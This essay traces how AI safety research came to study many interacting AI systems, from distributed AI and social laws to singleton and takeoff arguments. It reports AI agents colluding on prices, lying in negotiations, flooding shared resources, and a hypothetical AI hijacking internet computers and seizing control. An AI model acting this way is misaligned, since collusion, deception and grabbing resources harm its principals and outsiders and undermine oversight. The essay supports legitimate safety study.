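# How AI Safety Research Came to Study Many Interacting AI Systems

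## What multi-agent and multipolar AI risk mean

Multi-agent AI risk is the risk of harm that arises when AI systems interact and would not arise in the same way from one system alone. For example, two trading programs that react to each other's orders can push down a price that neither would have moved alone. Multipolar AI risk concerns a future in which many AI systems, or the people and organizations that own them, hold comparable power and none dominates.

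AI safety researchers study how advanced AI could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. For most of the field's first two decades, they focused on making a single system safe. A separate community had meanwhile worked on distributed AI, in which several programs cooperate to solve problems. Distributed AI began around 1980, the year Reid Smith published *The Contract Net Protocol*. Multi-agent systems research later absorbed most of it, and Nicholas Jennings, Katia Sycara and Michael Wooldridge surveyed the resulting field in *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development* (1998).

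### Agents, principals and alignment

An agent is a system that perceives, chooses and acts toward a goal with some independence. Most of the agents that now worry safety researchers run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, explains that software turns such a model into an agent by running it in a loop, in which the model plans a step, acts through whatever tools the software offers, observes the outcome and plans again. Under the study's definition, a model without the loop is not an agent. Self-driving cars and chess engines also have loops, so the word covers more than language models.

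An agent's principal is the person or body it acts for, such as a customer or a firm. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its principal, or people more widely, want. Critch and Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) defines it as the problem of ensuring that a system behaves well according to the values of another entity, which may be a human, an institution or humanity as a whole. The choice of entity matters because an agent that serves one customer may treat a second customer differently than an agent that serves humanity would.

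A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents whose actions affect one another. Reid and colleagues accept any channel of influence, including a folder that both agents read and write, but agents on unconnected machines have no such channel and do not form a system. Running copies of one design count as separate agents because each has its own context and behaves as a distinct entity, so ten copies that share a folder are a multi-agent system. Agents can also form a system without being designed to interact, as when assistants that act for different employees affect one another through a shared calendar.

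Multi-agent systems also differ in how many principals they involve. According to *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a June 2026 call for research proposals from the Cooperative AI Foundation, most current systems are teams of agents under a single principal, while systems in which different principals deploy agents on shared infrastructure are only starting to appear.

### Many systems, many powers, many developers

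Discussions of "many AIs" often conflate three situations: many AI systems interact, many AI systems hold comparable power, and many developers race to build advanced AI first. Any of these can occur without the other two.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's concept of a singleton distinguishes interaction among agents from comparable power among them. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy. Bostrom adds that a singleton could contain a great variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democratic state does. So a world may hold billions of interacting AI agents and still have one centre of power.

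The word "multipolar" comes from international relations. According to the EA Forum's entry on polarity (2021), scholars in that field call a system unipolar, bipolar or multipolar depending on whether it has one, two or more states or blocs as centres of power, though some writers call anything above one multipolar. AI writers mostly use the looser sense. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) has a chapter on multipolar scenarios, and Andrew Critch used the word in the title of *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). LessWrong's *Multipolar Scenarios*, an entry on a discussion site where much of this debate took place, applies the term to any scenario in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. That definition is so broad that it includes today's world. The narrower reading, in which power is comparable and no party dominates, is more informative about what such a future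 would be like.

A race between developers is a different problem, which concerns the incentives of laboratories and states. The harm may come from one badly tested system that never interacts with another. A race can even end multipolarity. Bostrom notes that an agency with a decisive technological lead could stop the others from catching up. Critch and Krueger also treat coordination failure between development teams separately from the aggregate behaviour of many interacting AI systems.

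Researchers have paid much less attention to the collective safety of many AI systems than to race incentives, at least where AI safety and AI ethics meet. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) examined how papers in each of those fields engage with the other's concerns. It found only six papers that took up collective safety, while roughly 14 to 16 percent engaged with race incentives. These figures measure exchange between the two fields, not the total volume of work, but grouping both subjects under "multi-agent" would hide the difference.

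### Two loyal agents and a shared reserve

Suppose two firms, A and B, share a reserve of computing time that stays productive only under light use. Each firm has an agent that decides whether to restrain its use or take all it can, without knowing the other's choice. The numbers show the value to each firm, with A's first.

| | B restrains | B takes |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
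| **A takes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both agents are perfectly loyal, and each cares only about its own firm's earnings. If B restrains, A earns 4 by taking and 3 by restraining. If B takes, A earns 1 by taking and 0 by restraining. Taking earns A one more in either case, so A takes. B faces the same choice and also takes, so the firms end at (1, 1) when both could have had (3, 3) by restraining. Game theorists call (1, 1) a Nash equilibrium because neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. They call a game with this structure a prisoner's dilemma.

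Neither agent has betrayed its firm. A more loyal or cleverer agent would make the same choice, because the loss comes from how the two firms' interests interact. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) distinguishes control problems, which exist between an agent and its principal, from cooperation problems, which exist between agents. The two agents in this example have only a cooperation problem.

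The same paper offers a way to measure the damage, as a share of the range between the worst and best values the firms could get. The best available outcome gives an average of 3 per firm and the equilibrium gives 1, a loss of 2. The range runs from 0, where each firm gets its worst possible value, to 4, where each gets its best, though no actual outcome gives both firms their best at once. The loss is therefore half the range. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the loss can come arbitrarily close to the entire range, even in a game with two players, two actions and a single equilibrium, and with agents that are perfectly aligned and individually faultless. For example, if the 3s rise to 3.9 and the 1s fall to 0.1, the agents still take, but they now lose 3.8 out of 4, or 95 percent.

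How much this example proves depends first on whom the agents are aligned with. If each agent instead pursues the firms' combined payoff, the outcome is worth 6 when both restrain, 4 when one takes and 2 when both take. Restraint is then better whatever the other agent does, and the problem disappears. So the example counts against aligning each agent with its own principal, but not against every meaning of "alignment". However, an agent that pursues the combined payoff brings its own firm 0 when it meets one aligned only with its own firm, so a firm that can choose its agent has an obvious reason to choose the second kind.

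The game also has only one round and no way to make a binding agreement. Agents that meet repeatedly can reward and punish each other, and agents that can sign enforceable contracts can agree to hold back. Sourbut and colleagues accept this and treat it as a matter of capability, since agents with better means of cooperation would not face a true prisoner's dilemma. Early evidence on whether current agents have such means is not encouraging. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reports that agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, even though they could talk to one another. In another experiment, agents managed job queues on a system of limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with automatic requests, up to 30 a second,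 and in one run 2.4 million requests produced 117 accepted jobs. The system's capacity was almost literally the shared reserve, and ordinary software work contains many such reserves. *Worse Together* (2026) gives computing clusters and merge queues, the waiting lines for changes to a common body of code, as examples of resources that different people's agents already share.

Perfect loyalty is an idealization. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cautions that none of the experiments it reviews on groups of aligned models establishes that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. Those experiments also often concern a mechanism other than conflicting interests. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 business and software tasks to teams of models and to single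 models. The teams served the business goals better but followed the developer's published rules of behaviour less closely. Their members had a common goal, so conflicting interests do not explain the result. The transcripts suggested that the division of labour was responsible, because agents with a narrow piece of the task overlooked the ethical limits on the whole.

The difference affects which remedies are available. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) found that appointing a safety lead and sharing a document of safety rules restored the good behaviour of the single model. But someone has to appoint the lead, and two rival firms drawing on the same reserve have nobody to do it. *Worse Together* makes the same point about systems that arise without a designer.

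### Miscoordination and collusion

The shared reserve is a case of conflict, in which agents with different goals reach one outcome when another available outcome would be better for some of them and worse for none. Small changes to the example produce the other two types of failure in the classification that *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) made standard.

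Suppose both agents have the same principal, and the reserve works well as long as they draw on it at different times. One convention gives A the mornings and B the afternoons, and the reverse works equally well. If both agents follow the same convention, the result is (3, 3). If A follows the first and B the second, both arrive in the morning and the result is (0, 0). Neither agent has an incentive to cheat or gains from the other's loss. This is miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to achieve it together. Communication often prevents this, but not always. When Anthropic had teams of agents build a computer game with a discussion forum and a shared code repository, agents on the company's older models submitted conflicting changes and then abandoned many of them.

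The original table can also illustrate collusion if A and B sell the same product. "Restrain" now means charging a high price, and "take" means undercutting the rival. The sellers do best together at (3, 3), but their prices also affect buyers. If buyers gain nothing when both prices are high and 6 when both are low, high prices are worth 6 to buyers and sellers combined, and low prices are worth 8. Mutual restraint, which solved the problem of the reserve, is now the harmful outcome. Collusion means that agents cooperate where people need them to compete or to check one another. Checking matters for safety because one agent that inspects another's work is useful only if the two do not cover for each other.

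Anthropic also tested the pricing case with three to eight agents, each trying to maximize its own profit. The agents explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel. Even without any direct channel, they matched one another's prices to the penny through a public board of listings, so banning private messages would not have prevented the price matching.

Training that makes agents better at cooperation should help with the reserve but could make the price-fixing worse. People still have to decide which kinds of cooperation they want, however loyal or skilled the agents are.

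### When a concern counts as part of the research agenda

A date for a concern depends on what counts as its arrival. Alan Turing, in a passage from 1951 that Critch and Krueger quote, expected thinking machines to "converse with each other to sharpen their wits" and eventually to take control. Hardly anyone would date multi-agent safety research from there. A more useful test has five stages:

1. Someone in the field mentions the concern.
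2. It becomes a problem class of its own, with a definition and a list of open questions.
3. It receives money and staff.
4. An institution exists to work on it.
5. Developers routinely test new models for it.

The stages occur at different times because they require different people to act and very different amounts of effort. One author can mention a problem in a paragraph, but establishing a problem class takes a document that researchers can work from. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, was such a document for accidents in a single system. Three appeared for interacting systems in 2020: Jesse Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Krueger's agenda, and *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* by Allan Dafoe and colleagues.

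Research funding requires a funder who ranks the problem above others. In June 2026, Google DeepMind and its partners offered up to $10 million for research on multi-agent AI safety (Google DeepMind, *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research*, 2026). An institution requires a longer commitment, but it can be founded early. The Cooperative AI Foundation existed before the 2025 classification, which it published as its first technical report.

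Routine tests come last, partly for technical reasons. Agents that each pass their own tests can still fail together, so Reid and colleagues conclude that testers must run the whole system for many rounds, configured as its owners will deploy it. A list of questions and answers will not reveal failures that build up over time. Hammond and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that developers built and tested AI systems in isolation, and Google DeepMind said much the same of most safety evaluations in June 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) credits multi-agent research with progress against miscoordination, conflict and collusion, but finds that its techniques have yet to reach the most advanced AI systems.

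The test applies to AI safety research, not to computer science as a whole. When Jim Doran and colleagues published *On Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* in 1997, the subject was already mature in their field, but safety researchers had not yet taken it up.

### Main documents, 1980 to 2026

| Date | Author or body | Document |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Smith | *The Contract Net Protocol* |
| 1998 | Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge | *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development* |
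| 2005 | Bostrom | *What is a Singleton?* |
| 2014 | Bostrom | *Superintelligence* |
| 2016 | Amodei and colleagues | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* |
| 2020 | Clifton | *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* |
| June 2020 | Critch and Krueger | *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* |
| December 2020 | Dafoe and colleagues | *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* |
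| March 2021 | Critch | *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* |
| February 2025 | Hammond and colleagues | *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* |
| June 2026 | Google DeepMind | *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* |
| August 2026 | Reid and colleagues | *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* |
| August 2026 | Anthropic | *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* |
| August 2026 | Singapore Consensus | *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* |

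## What distributed AI and multi-agent systems research had worked out before 2010

Distributed AI began as a small, almost entirely North American community. Its first workshop, on June 9–11, 1980, brought 22 people to Endicott House, a conference centre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Davis (1980) noted in *Report on the Workshop on Distributed AI* that they disagreed widely about what the topic was. They loosely agreed that it covered problems for which one problem solver on one machine seemed inappropriate. Davis reported in *Report on the Second Workshop on Distributed AI* that 25 people attended the second workshop in June 1981.

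Researchers in the field most often studied networks of sensors that track vehicles across a wide area. Each node detects only its own surroundings, and the sensors together produce more data than one central computer could process. Four of the nine project reports from 1980 touched on sensor networks. Researchers at the RAND Corporation simulated air traffic control and compared systems that divided the work by region, function, aircraft or plan. A group at Carnegie Mellon University was building software to manage a factory. Part of the interest was military. A US Navy laboratory sent a representative who wanted to link programs within and between ships, and another project used an air defence game as its test case.

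People often asked these researchers why they wanted to build many cooperating intelligences when nobody had yet built one. Nils Nilsson of SRI International, a research institute in California, replied in Davis's report that a sufficiently intelligent system might be so complex that it could work only as a collection of loosely connected parts. He also expected that a program able to reason about other programs would get better at reasoning about itself and its human user. AI safety researchers later studied single systems first, the order that the question had implied.

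The programs discussed at the 1980 workshop were all meant to cooperate. Davis described the field's concern as how to make an effective team out of "systems that are perfectly willing to accommodate one another". This was difficult because information was partial and communication was slow. In Davis's example of renovating a building, the rooms, wiring and plumbing can be planned separately, but the finished plans may be too incompatible to fix by patching. The planners have to exchange partial solutions while they work. In today's terms, the early field studied miscoordination and mostly did not study conflict.

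Distributed AI borrowed from logic and economics from the start. Nils Nilsson and Kurt Konolige used formal logic to represent what one agent believes about another's beliefs and goals, because an agent planning alongside others has to anticipate what they will do. Mark Fox at Carnegie Mellon drew on organization theory and on the economic theory of teams, whose members share a goal but have different information. Game theory, which also covers parties with opposed interests, became important in the mid-1980s. Much of the early work appeared at general AI conferences. The International Conference on Multi-Agent Systems first met in 1995, and in 2002 it merged with two other meetings to form AAMAS, which became the field's main conference.

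### The contract net

A machine with work to hand out must find another machine that is free and suited to the job. Smith (1977), in *The Contract Net*, introduced a method for this modelled on business contracts, and Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, specified it in full. The machine that hands out a task acts as its manager, and the machine that carries it out is the contractor. In Smith's simulated sensor network, an exchange between two machines, nodes 25 and 42, went as follows:

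1. Node 25 has plenty of processing power but no sensors. It announces a task to all nodes. The message gives the type of task and node 25's position, limits bidding to nodes in the same area that have sensors, lists what a bid must contain, and sets a deadline.
2. Node 42 has sensors but little processing power. It ranks the announcements it has heard by the distance to each manager. Shortly before the nearest manager's deadline, it sends a bid that gives its position and its three sensors, S1, S2 and T1.
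3. Node 25 compares the bids and picks a group of nodes that covers its area with a suitable mix of sensors. It awards node 42 a contract to supply data from S1 and S2.
4. Node 42 does the work and reports the results, either at the end or in instalments.

Managers and contractors choose each other in this procedure. Node 25 chooses contractors so that sensors are spread across its area, node 42 chooses a manager close by, and neither needs the other's criteria. The roles last only as long as the contract. Node 42 could also become a manager by splitting its task and announcing the pieces.

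No central machine assigns the work, so no single breakdown can stop the bidding. If a contractor fails, its manager can detect the failure and announce the task again. If nobody bids, the manager can ask for an immediate response to learn whether the other nodes are busy, ineligible or ranking the task too low. Smith also made bids binding, so a node with several outstanding bids might win more than one contract and have to queue them. This spreads the work less evenly, but letting nodes refuse contracts would have required extra messages.

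Despite the commercial vocabulary, node 42's bid contains no price. It describes the node's abilities, and node 25 accepts the description as true. That is reasonable when one organization owns every node, because nobody gains if node 42 wins a contract it cannot fulfil. But if node 42 belonged to a company that earned a fee for each contract, the company could program it to advertise a sensor it lacks. Smith designed the contract net to keep working when nodes break down, not to handle false bids, and the protocol has no step at which node 25 would check the claim.

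### Negotiation between programs with different owners

In *Deals Among Rational Agents* (1985), Jeffrey Rosenschein and Michael Genesereth of Stanford University dropped the assumption of a common goal. They gave agents with different goals a way to make deals, and showed that communication can let these agents coordinate some mutually beneficial actions that they otherwise could not. The two firms that share a reserve of computing time could use such a deal to commit their agents to restraint, but only if the deal was binding.

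Rosenschein later moved to Jerusalem. According to the Hebrew University page on the group's early research, the 1985 paper extended distributed AI to self-interested agents and the group coined the term "benevolent agents" for the components of earlier systems. Davis had used the word "benevolent" in 1980, but to describe the kind of cooperation the field wanted. Rosenschein and Genesereth treated benevolence as an assumption that might be false.

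If one organization owns all the programs in a system, it can install a better way of behaving in every one. When the programs belong to different owners, nobody has that power. The owners' engineers can at most agree on rules of interaction under which each program behaves acceptably while pursuing its own owner's interests. Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin developed this approach in *Rules of Encounter* (1994). They imagined engineers from rival computer companies at a standards meeting, choosing the rules by which their customers' digital assistants would schedule appointments with one another.

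Suppose, as a simple case, that a phone collects bids from three carriers, which could profitably carry a call for 18, 20 and 23 cents a minute, and picks the lowest. If the caller pays the winner its own bid, the cheapest carrier has a reason to guess what the others will bid and go just below them. If the caller instead pays the second-lowest bid, a carrier's own bid affects whether it wins but not how much it receives, so the cheapest carrier does best to bid its true 18 cents, and it receives 20. The economist William Vickrey had worked out this rule for auctions. However, the rule does not stop carriers from colluding. If the other two agree to bid 50 cents, the cheapest carrier wins and receives 50, and all three can share the gain at the caller's expense.

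Rosenschein and Zlotkin's best-known example shows how two delivery agents can agree on a division of work, and how one of them might cheat. The agents work on a ring road with eight stops, numbered 0 to 7 and one unit apart, with the post office at stop 0. Agent 1 has letters for stops 1 and 5, and agent 2 has one for stop 4. Both must return to the post office, and each wants to travel as little as possible. Working alone, each would travel 8 units. But one trip around the ring passes all three addresses, so one agent could deliver everything in 8 units while the other stays behind. If both are honest, they toss a coin for the job, and each travels 4 units on average.

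Now agent 1 hides its letter for stop 1. It appears to need to travel only 6 units, 3 to stop 5 and 3 back. It can therefore refuse to go around the whole ring, because no agent has to accept a deal that leaves it worse off than working alone. Agent 2 has to travel 8 units anyway, so it loses nothing by also taking the letter for stop 5. Agent 1 then travels only 2 units to deliver the hidden letter, instead of the 4 it could expect to travel without lying.

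Rosenschein and Zlotkin removed this incentive by changing what counts as a deal. Under the new rule, the agents hold a lottery in which agent 1 delivers all the declared letters with probability p, and agent 2 delivers them otherwise. An agent's gain is the distance it would have travelled alone minus the distance it now expects to travel. The agents choose the p that maximizes the product of their gains, a solution to bargaining problems that the mathematician John Nash had proposed. If agent 1 hides its letter, its apparent gain is 6 − 8p and agent 2's gain is 8 − 8(1 − p), or 8p. The product 8p(6 − 8p) is largest at p = 3/8. Agent 1 then goes around the ring with probability 3/8 and otherwise makes its secret 2-unit trip, so it expects to travel

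(3/8 × 8) + (5/8 × 2) = 4.25 units.

With honest declarations the same rule gives p = 1/2 and 4 units. The lie now costs agent 1 a quarter of a unit.

Rosenschein and Zlotkin proved that, beyond this one example, an agent never benefits from hiding a task under such a lottery, provided that doing two sets of tasks together never takes more work than doing them separately. An agent can also invent a letter to make its round look longer. If the letter does not exist, the agent risks having to hand it over, and a large enough penalty will deter it. But an agent that can write a real letter on the spot avoids that risk, and on some road networks it still benefits from the lie. To rule out all three lies, Rosenschein and Zlotkin needed a stronger condition, that an extra set of tasks must never add more work to a long list than to a shorter list contained in it. Shared database queries meet this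 condition, but delivery rounds in general do not, so designers can guarantee honesty only if they know in advance what sort of work the agents will do.

### Social laws

Robots that negotiated at every encounter in a corridor would get little else done, and a central controller could receive more requests than it could handle. This was a practical concern at Stanford, where one project planned to fill a building with about 100 mobile robots, each with a program written by some member of the department. Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz, also at Stanford, proposed to prevent most conflicts in advance by forbidding certain actions to all agents. They published a preliminary version in *On the Synthesis of Useful Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies* (1992) and the fuller theory in *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (1995).

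In their formal model, each agent has a set of possible states and a set of actions that move it between states. A constraint (a, φ) forbids an agent from taking action a in any state where condition φ holds. A social law is a set of constraints, with at most one for each action. The designer selects focal states, which agents may need to reach. A law is useful if, for any two focal states s₁ and s₂, an agent in s₁ has a plan that uses only permitted actions and is certain to reach s₂, whatever the other agents lawfully do.

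Suppose robots travel both ways along a corridor whose two ends are the focal states, and each robot can keep right, keep left or wait. With no law, a robot that keeps right may reach the far end or may hit an oncoming robot that has kept to its own left, so no plan guarantees arrival. A law against keeping left is useful because it prevents these collisions. If the law also forbids keeping right, the robots can only wait, so the law is useless even though it prevents every collision. The designer has to stop agents from obstructing each other while leaving each one enough freedom to reach its own goals.

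Shoham and Tennenholtz worked out a larger case, with robots on an n-by-n grid. Their simplest law makes every robot follow one winding route through all the squares without stopping. The robots need no sensors and cannot collide, but travel is very slow. On a 100-by-100 grid, a robot may have to make 9,999 moves to reach the square right behind it.

A second law assumes that each robot can detect others one square away. It makes some rows and columns one-way streets that alternate in direction, and the robot that reaches a junction first goes first. To visit a square between the streets, a robot must enter the block at a set point and follow a fixed procedure that includes a long wait. Robots still choose their own destinations and plan their own routes. If there are few robots relative to the size of the grid, a trip that takes t steps on an empty grid takes at most about t + 2n under this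 law, so a trip of length n takes at most about three times as long as it would without traffic. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that no collisions occur as long as every robot obeys the law.

They designed these traffic laws by hand, and then asked whether a computer could find a useful law from a description of the agents and their focal states. In general, this problem is NP-complete, which means that a computer can check a proposed law quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The proof uses a standard logic puzzle, in which each variable must be set to true or false so that every statement on a list, such as "x or y or not z", is true. Each statement becomes a step the agent must take. The agent can take that step with the action for "x" only if the law forbids the action for "not x". A law that lets the agent through every step therefore gives a solution to the puzzle,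 so a fast way to find laws would also solve such puzzles quickly.

Shoham and Tennenholtz did not find this too discouraging, because a designer has to compute a law only once, before the agents start work. They also identified easier cases. One requires few possible moves from each state, a fixed number of focal states, and plans that are short and follow a predictable path. If the designer drops the limit on focal states or either requirement on plans, the problem becomes NP-complete again. In another, an agent's state consists of separate components, such as its position and the angle of its arm, and only a few laws affect each component. The work in these cases grows moderately with the number of states, but the number of states doubles with each on-off component, so an agent with 30 of them has about a billion states.

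The whole theory depends on agents obeying the laws. Shoham and Tennenholtz acknowledged this at the end of the 1995 paper by asking, "How vulnerable is the society to rogue agents?" Tennenholtz (1998) conceded that the theory had neglected the stability of its laws. When different people design the agents, it may be irrational for some agents to follow a given law. With the shared reserve, for example, each firm would gain by building an agent that ignores a law against taking all it can. Social laws therefore solve miscoordination well, but they solve conflict only if somebody can enforce them.

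### Two warnings about safety

In *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington directly raised the question of harm to people. They subtitled the paper "a call to arms" and warned that society would reject autonomous agents unless researchers found a credible way to make them safe. The title refers to science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's First Law, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm.

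Their own examples were more ordinary. A robot fills a pothole as instructed but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. A software agent told to bring disk use below 90 percent does so by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody has backed up.

Weld and Etzioni translated part of Asimov's law into two kinds of constraint on a planning program, which works out a sequence of actions before it acts. The first, dont-disturb(C), means that if condition C holds at the start, no action in the plan may make it false. The second, restore(C), lets the agent make C false but requires it to make C true again by the end of the plan. For example, an agent that decompresses a file to read it must compress it again afterward. A dont-disturb constraint overrides the user's orders, which in turn override a restore constraint. An agent would therefore refuse to destroy a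 document even if ordered to, but would leave a file uncompressed if its orders required that.

In the disk example, the constraint is that every document must either remain on the disk or have a copy on tape. The planner considers deleting *paper.tex* and detects that this would violate the constraint. It then has four options. It can go ahead if the protected condition was already false at the start, which does not apply here. It can look for circumstances in which the action would do no harm, but deletion always removes the file. It can add a step that makes the effect harmless, such as first copying the file to tape. Or it can reject the deletion and look for another way to free up space. Weld and Etzioni showed that the planner can check each new action quickly, though the constraints may still lengthen the search for a complete plan.

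They had considered giving the agent a numerical measure of how good or bad each outcome is. That would have allowed finer judgements, but the agent might have had to compare every possible plan to find the best one. Their constraints were cruder but required less computation. The constraints also referred only to the state of the world when the agent received its order, so the agent did not have to repair damage that others had already done.

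Although this work came out of research on software agents, its formal model contained only one agent. Weld and Etzioni assumed that the agent has complete and correct information and is the only cause of change in its world, though they discussed relaxing these assumptions at the end of the paper. With a second agent, the guarantee can fail. For example, the first agent copies *paper.tex* to tape, the second wipes the tape to make room for its own files, and the first then deletes the original. Each agent's plan would have been safe if it had been acting alone. Seven years later, Pynadath and Tambe (2001) published a direct response, *Revisiting Asimov's First Law*, at a workshop on intelligent agents, so the call did at least reach multi-agent researchers.

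The second warning did concern interaction, but it came from people who build computer systems. Mogul (2006), in *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems*, pointed out that complex systems often behave in ways that are hard to predict from their components. He predicted that unwanted behaviour of this kind would become more common as software grew more complex, interconnected and widespread. For example, suppose a server slows down for a moment and hundreds of machines get no answer. Each machine sensibly resends its request, but the repeated requests keep the server slow. The agents that flooded a job queue in Anthropic's 2026 experiment failed in much the same way.

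Mogul had modest harms in mind. In *Emergent Misbehavior*, a set of lecture slides, John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, summarizes Mogul's examples as mostly drawn from operating systems and networks, where performance or fairness suffers. Rushby also doubted that such failures are truly emergent and thought that most are merely unexpected. This distinction matters for prevention because an engineer can learn to foresee a failure that is merely unexpected. Even so, Mogul had described in general terms how sound components can produce a faulty whole, ten years before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* set out an agenda about accidents in a single system.

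### Why the field did not describe its subject as AI risk

By the 2000s, multi-agent researchers had formal accounts of collisions, deception and rules that agents might refuse to follow. Shoham and Tennenholtz used the word "safety" in a sense common in computer science, meaning that a specified bad event never happens. In their case, the event was two robots occupying the same square. Calling this work a theory of AI risk would attribute later concerns to it.

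The agents in this research were narrow, in that their designers specified in advance everything they could do. In the theory of social laws, the designer lists every state and every action before the agents start, and a law can forbid only an action on the list. Rosenschein and Zlotkin's delivery agents could lie only in the three ways the analysis defined. Specifying the actions in advance made proofs possible and suited robots and scheduling programs whose abilities their makers knew, but it gave nobody a reason to ask what an agent might do that its designer had not thought of.

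Most of the theory also assumed that somebody could set the rules. This was the network's owner for the contract net, the designer of the whole robot society for social laws, and a committee of companies for negotiation. Later work added reputation systems, electronic institutions, shared agent languages and computational markets, most of which also needed somebody to run them or set a standard. Tennenholtz's concession in 1998 shows that researchers saw the weakness, but they treated it as the next technical problem. They had little reason to worry as long as the people who wrote the rules could also switch the system off and change the rules.

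Researchers usually treated failure as waste. Smith considered idle machines and surplus messages, Shoham and Tennenholtz considered time and energy, and Rosenschein and Zlotkin considered distance travelled. Air traffic control and air defence were exceptions, since lives depend on both, but the 1980 project reports on them discussed reliability and changing workloads. They did not single out interaction among well-functioning programs as a danger to the people those programs served. That emphasis is understandable, since the researchers were working with simulations and a game.

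The field's standards of success also left out people who weren't party to a deal. Rosenschein and Zlotkin called a deal efficient if no agent in it could do better without another doing worse. Ignoring outsiders makes no difference when two delivery agents share a round, because nobody else is worse off. But two sellers that agree on a high price can also meet this standard, even though their customers pay more.

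## The single dominant AI and the multipolar objection to it

Multi-agent researchers wrote rules for programs whose actions they had listed in advance. The people who started AI safety research had in mind a machine whose abilities nobody could list, because it would be cleverer than its designers. They also had an argument that only one such machine would matter. Several authors contributed to it over half a century, and it has six steps:

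1. A machine that is better than people at designing machines will design still better ones, and so improve itself repeatedly.
2. This improvement will be fast, taking weeks or months rather than decades.
3. It will be local, meaning that it happens within one project that uses a tiny part of the world's resources.
4. The project will therefore gain a decisive lead, large enough to stop every rival.
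5. The AI or its owners will use that lead, which creates a singleton.
6. The future will then depend on one system of goals, which has to be right the first time.

### How the argument works

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that machine self-improvement would lead to an "intelligence explosion." He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better ones. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* quotes this condition. Good did not say in this passage how fast the explosion would be or whether it would happen in one laboratory or across a whole industry.

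Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in *Hard Takeoff* (2008) that an AI able to rewrite itself could improve very quickly. People improve their technology with brains that stay much the same, but such an AI would also improve its own ability to make improvements. Yudkowsky compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond instead of spending it. He expected the process either to peter out or to "go FOOM", his term for explosive growth. He thought growth at a pace people could follow was unlikely, because it would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

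A simple equation helps to show what this claim requires. Let y be a system's ability and suppose it grows at the rate

dy/dt = m·yᵏ,

where m sets the pace and k measures how strongly ability helps to produce more ability. If k is below 1, percentage growth slows down. If k equals 1, ability grows like compound interest. If k is above 1, ability becomes infinite after a finite time, at least on paper. Starting from y = 1 with m = 0.1 per year, ability doubles about every seven years if k = 1, and explodes after ten years if k = 2. But if k = 1.1, the explosion takes a hundred years. A process can therefore be explosive in the mathematical sense and still be slow. Someone commenting under Yudkowsky's post made a similar objection, that compound growth has no sharp line between slow and fast. The equation also works equally well if y is the ability of an entire economy, so it gives no support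 to the claim that the explosion would be local.

Yudkowsky doubted that any mathematics could predict the course of a takeoff, and he argued from possible jumps rather than an equation. For example, an AI running on a thousand processors might calculate that its planned improvements will take fifty years, then take over poorly defended computers on the internet. Even if 10,000 times the computing power made it only ten times faster, the fifty years would shrink to five, and every later improvement would run on the larger system.

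Yudkowsky also argued that one large mind would do better than a group. A human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees are no substitute for a human. A thousand scientists who have read a whole field between them must exchange ideas in words, which is slow, while a single mind that had read everything could connect the ideas directly. He thought people work in large groups only because they cannot build one big person. He complained that those who praise groups had never compared a hundred people with one mind fifty times human size. Nobody had made that comparison, so his own view was also untested in this way. Some researchers have since argued that general intelligence could first arise from many agents working together.

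Bostrom's *Superintelligence* explained how rapid AI improvement could turn a modest head start into a decisive lead. In an example that the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote, an AI takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover point, after which its own work drives most of its improvement. It takes another three months to become strongly superintelligent. A project with a six-month head start reaches that level while its nearest rival is still three months short of the crossover.

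Whether the leading AI would use its lead depends above all on its goals. In the 2008 debate described below, Yudkowsky imagined an AI with no concern for people that could either share its technology and trade, for a payoff of 10, or take over the universe, for a payoff of 1,000. He expected it to take over. An AI with good goals might gain the same power and leave people alone.

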